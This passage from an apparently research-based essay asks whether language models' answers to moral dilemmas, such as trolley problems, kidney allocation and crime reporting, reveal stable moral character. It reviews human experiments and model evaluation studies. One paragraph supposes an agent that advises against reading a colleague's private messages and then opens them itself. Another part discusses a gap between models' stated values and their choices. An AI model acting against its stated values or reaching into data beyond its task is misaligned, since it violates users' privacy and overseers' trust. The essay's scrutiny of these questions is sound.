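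This kind of pluralism can mislead people who ask for advice. Of the 100 people who asked about the kidney, 40 would hear that the 18-year-old should get it, with no hint that most people disagreed. The model would also repeat prejudiced answers as often as people give them, unless its developers ruled those answers out. Someone also has to choose which population the model should match, and the share of that population giving each answer can only be estimated. With 32 respondents, a measured share of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

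A chatbot could give both sides much of what they want in a single reply. It might recommend choosing the parent with moderate confidence, give the best reason for choosing the 18-year-old, and add that about 60% of people surveyed would choose the parent. Russo and colleagues similarly suggest a reply that combines several perspectives. The 60% figure would have to come from a real survey, since models' own estimates of what people in a given country think can be badly wrong.

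## What dilemma answers show about moral character

Training and prompting can bring a model's answers closer to people's, but its answer to a dilemma may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Moral character usually means stable dispositions to notice what matters morally, weigh it, and act on it in many situations. An honest person tells the truth to friends and strangers, even when a lie would be convenient, and not only when answering a questionnaire about lying.

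Suppose a model says it would report a colleague for fraud, and someone concludes that the model is fair-minded. That conclusion depends on three assumptions, any of which can be false while the others are true. The first is that the model would give the same answer on another day or if the question were worded differently. The second is that the answer comes from a general concern for fairness, and not from something peculiar to the question. The third is that this concern would affect what the model does when nobody has mentioned ethics, such as while it sorts a company's invoices.

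Psychologists have tested the last one on people, by comparing what they say about trolley problems with what they do in a similar situation.

### When people faced the choice for real

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a trolley problem with live mice. One at a time, 192 students entered a laboratory and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, and the students learned this right afterwards. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

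Of the students who imagined the choice, 66% said they would press the button. Of those who faced it, 84% did.

All the students had also read ten written dilemmas and rated, on a five-point scale, how appropriate it was to sacrifice someone for the greater good. These ratings predicted the imagined choice. Each extra point multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14, which would raise a typical student's probability of pressing from 66% to about 81%. In the laboratory, each extra point multiplied the odds by only 1.35, enough to raise the probability from 84% to about 88%, and this effect could easily be due to chance. However, students in the laboratory who had approved more of sacrifice in the written dilemmas reported less doubt and less discomfort.

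The contrast between the two groups is weak evidence that written dilemmas predict what people say they would do but not what they actually do. Two other psychologists, Evans and Brandt, tested the contrast directly and did not find a significant difference. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this point and added that their samples gave them less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for the laboratory odds ratio, calculated from the published test, runs from 0.7 to 2.7, so the true link could be as strong as the one for the imagined choice, or there could be none.

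The groups also differed in timing. One group made the imagined choice after the written dilemmas, apparently in the same session, while the other visited the laboratory one or two weeks later. People may answer similar questions more consistently when they answer them close together, which would strengthen the link between the dilemma answers and the imagined choice without making those answers a better measure of anyone's morals.

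Some critics doubted that the students believed the shocks were real. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that many people know about famous experiments with fake shocks. On average, the students thought there was a 55% chance that no shock would come. Bostyn and colleagues got the same results when they left out the 12 students who were certain there would be no shock, and most students said they had felt very uncomfortable. Still, students who half expected a trick weren't facing quite the choice the researchers intended.

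Colman and colleagues found the opposite shift in their earlier work, where participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage lost a meal instead of five children.

| Harm, and who chose | Would act, imagined choice | Acted, real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks to mice, students | 66% | 84% |
| Lost meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Lost meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

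Bostyn and Roets reply that the meals existed only because of the experiment, so the children gained food whatever anyone chose. They add that the children would eat or miss the meals weeks later, on another continent. That may well explain the difference. It also means that nobody can correct for the gap between imagined and real choices by assuming it is always in the same direction.

Later experiments found a clearer link between dilemma answers and behavior. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose between letting two people receive painful electric shocks and having a third person receive one instead. All three people were working with the researchers, but the shocks were real. Answers to traditional written dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did. Bostyn describes the link as "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

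Each participant then faced the same choice again after watching the shocks. About a third switched, and Bostyn reports that knowing a person's first choice did not help to predict the second. Two-thirds could still repeat their choice if most people preferred the same option in both rounds. If 79% chose it each time, and a person's two choices were unrelated, 33% would switch (2 × 0.79 × 0.21).

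The participants' reasons suggest that many of the switches were deliberate. One said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." These participants wanted to spread the pain evenly, so a steady concern for fairness led them to act differently the second time. Others may have stuck to one rule, and the two groups could cancel each other out in the statistics. Whether people repeat a choice is therefore an unreliable sign of whether they have a stable disposition.

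Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, brought back 301 people who had answered trolley questions four to five years earlier and gave them 15 scenarios in which the trolley would destroy other participants' $1 bonuses instead of killing anyone. One scenario, picked at random, had real consequences. People whose earlier answers had always minimized deaths were more likely to minimize lost bonuses (one-sided p = 0.003).

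The link is surprisingly durable, although only a dollar was at stake. Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind, best predicted the choices about money. Measures of cruelty, narcissism and similar traits did not predict more harmful choices. Dickinson suggests that cognitive reflection may connect the old answers to the new ones, so the link may not be between moral traits.

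People's written answers to dilemmas seem somewhat related to how they act, but not closely enough to predict with any confidence what one person will do.

### What approval of a sacrifice measures

Even a stable answer can come from quite different characters. In the mouse study, students who approved of sacrifice on paper tended to enjoy difficult thinking more (a correlation of 0.23) and to score higher for psychopathic traits (0.24), though neither trait predicted who pressed the button. One student might approve of sacrifice because every life counts, and another because harming somebody doesn't trouble them much.

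The utilitarianism questionnaire that Marraffini and colleagues gave to models measures impartial concern for others and willingness to cause harm on separate scales, whereas a single trolley answer doesn't distinguish between them. A language model's answer may also reflect a count of the lives at stake, or it may repeat the answer given in most written discussions of this famous puzzle.

Critics also object that sacrificial dilemmas are too strange to reveal much about ordinary morality. Commenting on an essay by Conway in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Guy Kahane of the University of Oxford suggests that the moral dilemmas we care about go far beyond trolley-style scenarios. Most people will never have to choose which of several strangers dies, but they will have to notice when a quiet colleague is in trouble or decide whether to keep an inconvenient promise.

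Defenders answer that people often face choices with the same structure, even if runaway trolleys are rare. Dickinson gives the examples of a company that closes one unit to save the rest of its jobs, and of doctors who decide which patients to treat first. Bostyn and Roets count every white lie, because telling one means actively doing wrong for a greater good. That stretches the category a long way. Someone who lies to spare a friend's feelings knows the friend, expects to see them again, and may have to keep up the lie, and a dilemma about five strangers includes none of this.

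The shock experiment shows how much a short dilemma can leave out. Some participants wanted to spare the person sitting alone, because the other two at least had each other. Some said fate had chosen the seats and they did not want to be responsible for the victim. An experimenter who recorded only whether each participant shocked one person or two would group those who wanted to spare the lone person with people who refuse to cause harm on principle.

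Plunkett and Greene offer a better defense in another reply to the mouse study. They argue that the dilemmas are meant to reveal how people think, for instance by comparing the trolley lever with the footbridge, rather than to measure character. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) also defend the dilemmas in *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?* They argue that few people ever face such choices, but everyone judges those who do, and dilemmas help to explain these judgments.

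Both defenses also apply to research on models. If GPT-4o answers the lever and footbridge cases differently, that is evidence about which features of a story affect its verdict, but not about how it would run a hospital's waiting list.

### What models judge, predict and choose

Some of what separates imagined from real choices in people has no obvious counterpart in a language model. A hypothetical question about mice and a real task in a laboratory's control software both reach the model as text, and it doesn't see the animals in either case. But the form of the text can matter a great deal. The older models that Schröder and colleagues tested often missed a change of meaning when only a word or a letter had changed, whereas the recent models Huang tested took much the same positions in free replies as in ratings.

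It is harder to show that a stable answer reflects a general concern. The kidney stories that Hosseini and colleagues used help because they follow one moral judgment through several stages. The researchers asked whether the patient with unhealthy habits was responsible for the behavior, then for the disease, and then for being denied the kidney. They also asked who should get the kidney.

Models and people gave almost the same ratings of responsibility for the behavior, as an earlier section described, but they made different decisions about the kidney. Among people, 67.6% gave it to the patient without the bad habit, while models did so in 9.4% of answers when they reasoned first and 24.7% when they did not. Most of the other answers were for a random choice.

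The models' choices were consistent with their ratings. They rated it unfair to decide on the basis of behavior (5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people), and then declined to do so. The researchers read the reasoning of models that had rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random. In most of it, the models acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside for fairness. The models also preferred a random choice when the researchers asked only about the kidney, without the questions about blame and fairness, and when they called the option "flip a coin".

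So "treats patients equally" would describe these models' character better than "holds people responsible", but it needs qualifying. The models chose the nonsmoker 12% of the time in stories about lung cancer treatment and 23% of the time in stories about hip replacement. Most of the difference came from a few models. Claude Haiku without reasoning always chose at random for kidneys and lungs, but gave the hip operation to the nonsmoker in 85% of its answers. In the hip stories, smoking had not caused the illness but would complicate recovery. Perhaps Haiku ignores blame but considers who will benefit more, which is a defensible policy and more specific than equal treatment.

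The models also made allowances for patients who could not have known about the health risk, while people's judgments barely changed. Models that answered without reasoning beforehand chose the other patient 37.4% of the time when the patient had known about the risk, and 12.6% of the time when the patient could not have known.

The same paper contrasts this pattern with a "value-action gap" that Shen, Clark and Mitra described in 2025, in which a model's stated values differ from its choices in scenarios. Such a gap is evidence against inferring a model's character from the values it states. However, the choices in scenarios are still answers, since in both kinds of study the model "acts" only by naming an option.

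*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares how six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answer three questions about a person who witnesses a crime. The questions are whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it?" The crime ranges from a shove in a hallway to a beating that puts the victim in the hospital, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative.

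On average, the models judged reporting a culprit to be right more than 90% of the time, and answered that they would do it themselves about as often. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was close to them. When a best friend burgled a house, o3-mini answered that reporting was right because personal relationships should not outweigh the duty to act, but predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty.

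The researchers call this an inconsistency and worry that the models recognize how loyalty influences people without letting it affect their own decisions, but it is consistent to think that people ought to report a crime and to expect that many won't. A person who thought reporting was right and then did it would seem to have integrity. The worry makes more sense as a criticism of the models' values, because they gave little weight to family loyalty, which is a moral duty in its own right in many cultures.

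The study also provides little evidence of whether the models' predictions were accurate. Four members of the research team labeled 80 of the stories, and their labels correlated well with the predictions. According to the paper, though, the labelers were deciding whether each case should be reported, which is closer to the first question than to the second.

A chatbot also risks nothing by saying "I would report it", since it has no brother to lose. Nearly every model gives this reply, whereas the students in the mouse study disagreed with one another about what they would do. The reply therefore does little to distinguish one model from another. To use invented numbers, suppose half of all models would really report a crime they came across at work, and that 98% of those models say they would, as do 90% of the rest. Hearing a model say yes would then raise the probability that it would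 report from 50% to 52%, since 0.98/(0.98 + 0.90) is 0.52.

### How seldom the tests let a model act

A more direct test would have the model act, but such tests were rare in the research Snoswell and colleagues surveyed. Of the 69 papers, 66 used fixed cases, and only two put models in interactive scenarios that changed with the models' choices. The survey covers papers only up to July 2025.

More than half of the papers used invented dilemmas, and only 14 drew on real events or real people's accounts. In nearly every paper, the researchers had already picked out the facts that mattered. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. By their assessment, only one paper, by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2021, gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find the moral problem in it.

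This omission matters because moral character includes noticing what is morally important. Someone who reasons well about a neglected child in a seminar but fails to notice the one next door lacks something important. Kilov and colleagues found that some models which did well on published cases did worse than the public when nothing in the story drew attention to what mattered.

Snoswell and colleagues also separate understanding moral reasons from acting on them. In people the two usually develop together, though imperfectly. They argue that current models understand far more than their behavior reflects, and that this is unsurprising because a language model is not an integrated individual. If that is right, tests of understanding will overestimate character in models more than they do in people. But developers might also be able to use a model's good judgment of other models' behavior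 to train better behavior.

Asking a model for its reasons doesn't establish how it reached its verdict. About half of the papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none examined whether those reasons had produced the verdicts. A model could reach its answer in some other way and then write the kind of argument that usually accompanies it. Kasat and colleagues meant something similar when they accused models of moral ventriloquism.

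*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 Nature paper by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, bases its recommendations on a related distinction. It uses "moral performance" to mean producing morally appropriate output, and "moral competence" to mean producing it on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

Two models might both advise a doctor to tell a patient about a serious diagnosis, one because the patient has a right to decide about treatment and the other because texts about medical ethics usually recommend honesty. Their answers will match until a patient clearly says they don't want to know. The first model should then change its advice, or at least give it less firmly, but the second may not.

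Haas and colleagues think competence matters for predicting what a model will do next, as well as for deciding how much credit it deserves. UAB, the magazine of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May works, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants. A hospital that did so would face combinations of facts that no test had included. Good answers on the tested cases would reassure the hospital only if the model had reached them for reasons that also apply to the new cases.

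The paper recommends both adversarial and confirmatory tests. Schröder and colleagues' altered scenarios come close to an adversarial test, because they would expose a model that relied on familiar wording. A confirmatory test might check that advice changes when a relevant fact changes. The paper also says that moral pluralism makes testing difficult. People around the world use the same few models but disagree about which considerations are relevant, so there is no single list of right reasons to test against.

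Zhu and Lazar think that critics have underrated models' moral reasoning. But they accept that their own results, which show that a model can list most of the considerations in a dilemma, leave open whether those considerations determine its judgment.

Skeptics can go too far in demanding that a model judge for the right reasons. If a model responded to the relevant facts in every new case they could devise, calling its reasoning an imitation would no longer help anyone predict its behavior. The dispute would then be about consciousness or moral credit, and people who wanted to know how the model would behave could ignore it.

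### When the answer is the act

The experiments with mice and shocks compare what people say they would do with what they actually do, but a chatbot often acts by giving an answer. When someone asks whether to report a brother for fraud, the chatbot's reply is its conduct. If it reliably recommends reporting, it has a disposition that affects people, whatever is going on inside it and whether or not it would make the same choice in the user's place.

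Studies of dilemma answers can reveal a model's dispositions, so they are not all mere talk. A disposition, in the ordinary sense, is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Something can have a disposition without having motives, as fragile glass does. If a model gives the same advice across different wordings, answer formats and languages, some disposition explains the agreement, and developers and users have reason to know about it.

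But chatbots can give different advice in a test than in a conversation. The models that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested blamed the narrator much less often when they were given only a forum story than when they had to begin with a verdict. A firm verdict on a multiple-choice question may therefore reflect only how a chatbot tends to answer such questions. Researchers who want to learn how a chatbot advises people need to send it the kind of messages that people send.

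The reply also applies only to advice. Developers increasingly let models use software on someone's behalf, and a model doing this can act against its own advice, much as a person can. For example, it might advise a user never to read a colleague's private messages, then open them itself while looking for a lost invoice. Its answers about privacy would be some evidence of whether it would do this, but weaker evidence than a record of which files it opened.

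### Evidence for a claim about character

Snoswell and colleagues propose looking for a reasonable agent instead of one that agrees with the majority. A reasonable agent's verdicts stay within the range that reasonable people accept, and it can give adequate reasons for them. It treats morally similar cases alike, and its mistakes are reasonable. They argue that this standard is practical because other people can predict how such an agent will respond and take precautions against its errors. Two models could give opposite answers to a dilemma about a kidney and both meet the standard.

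A claim about a model's character also needs evidence of how the model behaves. For example, the kidney and lung stories support the claim that several models treat patients equally whatever their past behavior. That evidence would be stronger if researchers first recorded predictions of what each model would do in a kind of case it had not yet seen. Personality questionnaires are likewise trustworthy only if they predict something other than answers to the same questionnaire.

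The next test could give the model a long waiting list to manage, with one line in one patient's notes saying they smoke. Researchers would run the task many times with and without that line and compare where the patient ended up. If the patient's place was the same on average, the model's equal treatment would extend from its answers to its actions.

It might also mean that the model failed to take the line into account. A version in which smoking makes an operation less likely to succeed would help to tell these explanations apart. If the model does take it into account, its answers should at least mention the risk in that version, and still disregard smoking where it has no medical bearing. Researchers could also have a simulated manager complain that smokers waste the hospital's money, to test whether the disposition survives disagreement, as a character trait should. Testing people on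 the same lists would show how much inconsistency to expect from a conscientious administrator.

Passing all of these tests would justify a fairly narrow claim about one version of a model in one sort of job. Broader claims would be risky, since people in the mouse and shock experiments were hard to predict from one setting to the next, even though they kept the same body and memories. A chatbot's developer can also change its training, its instructions or the software around it without telling anyone, as may have happened with GPT-4o during Himmelreich's tests. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the tests for as long as the hospital used the model.
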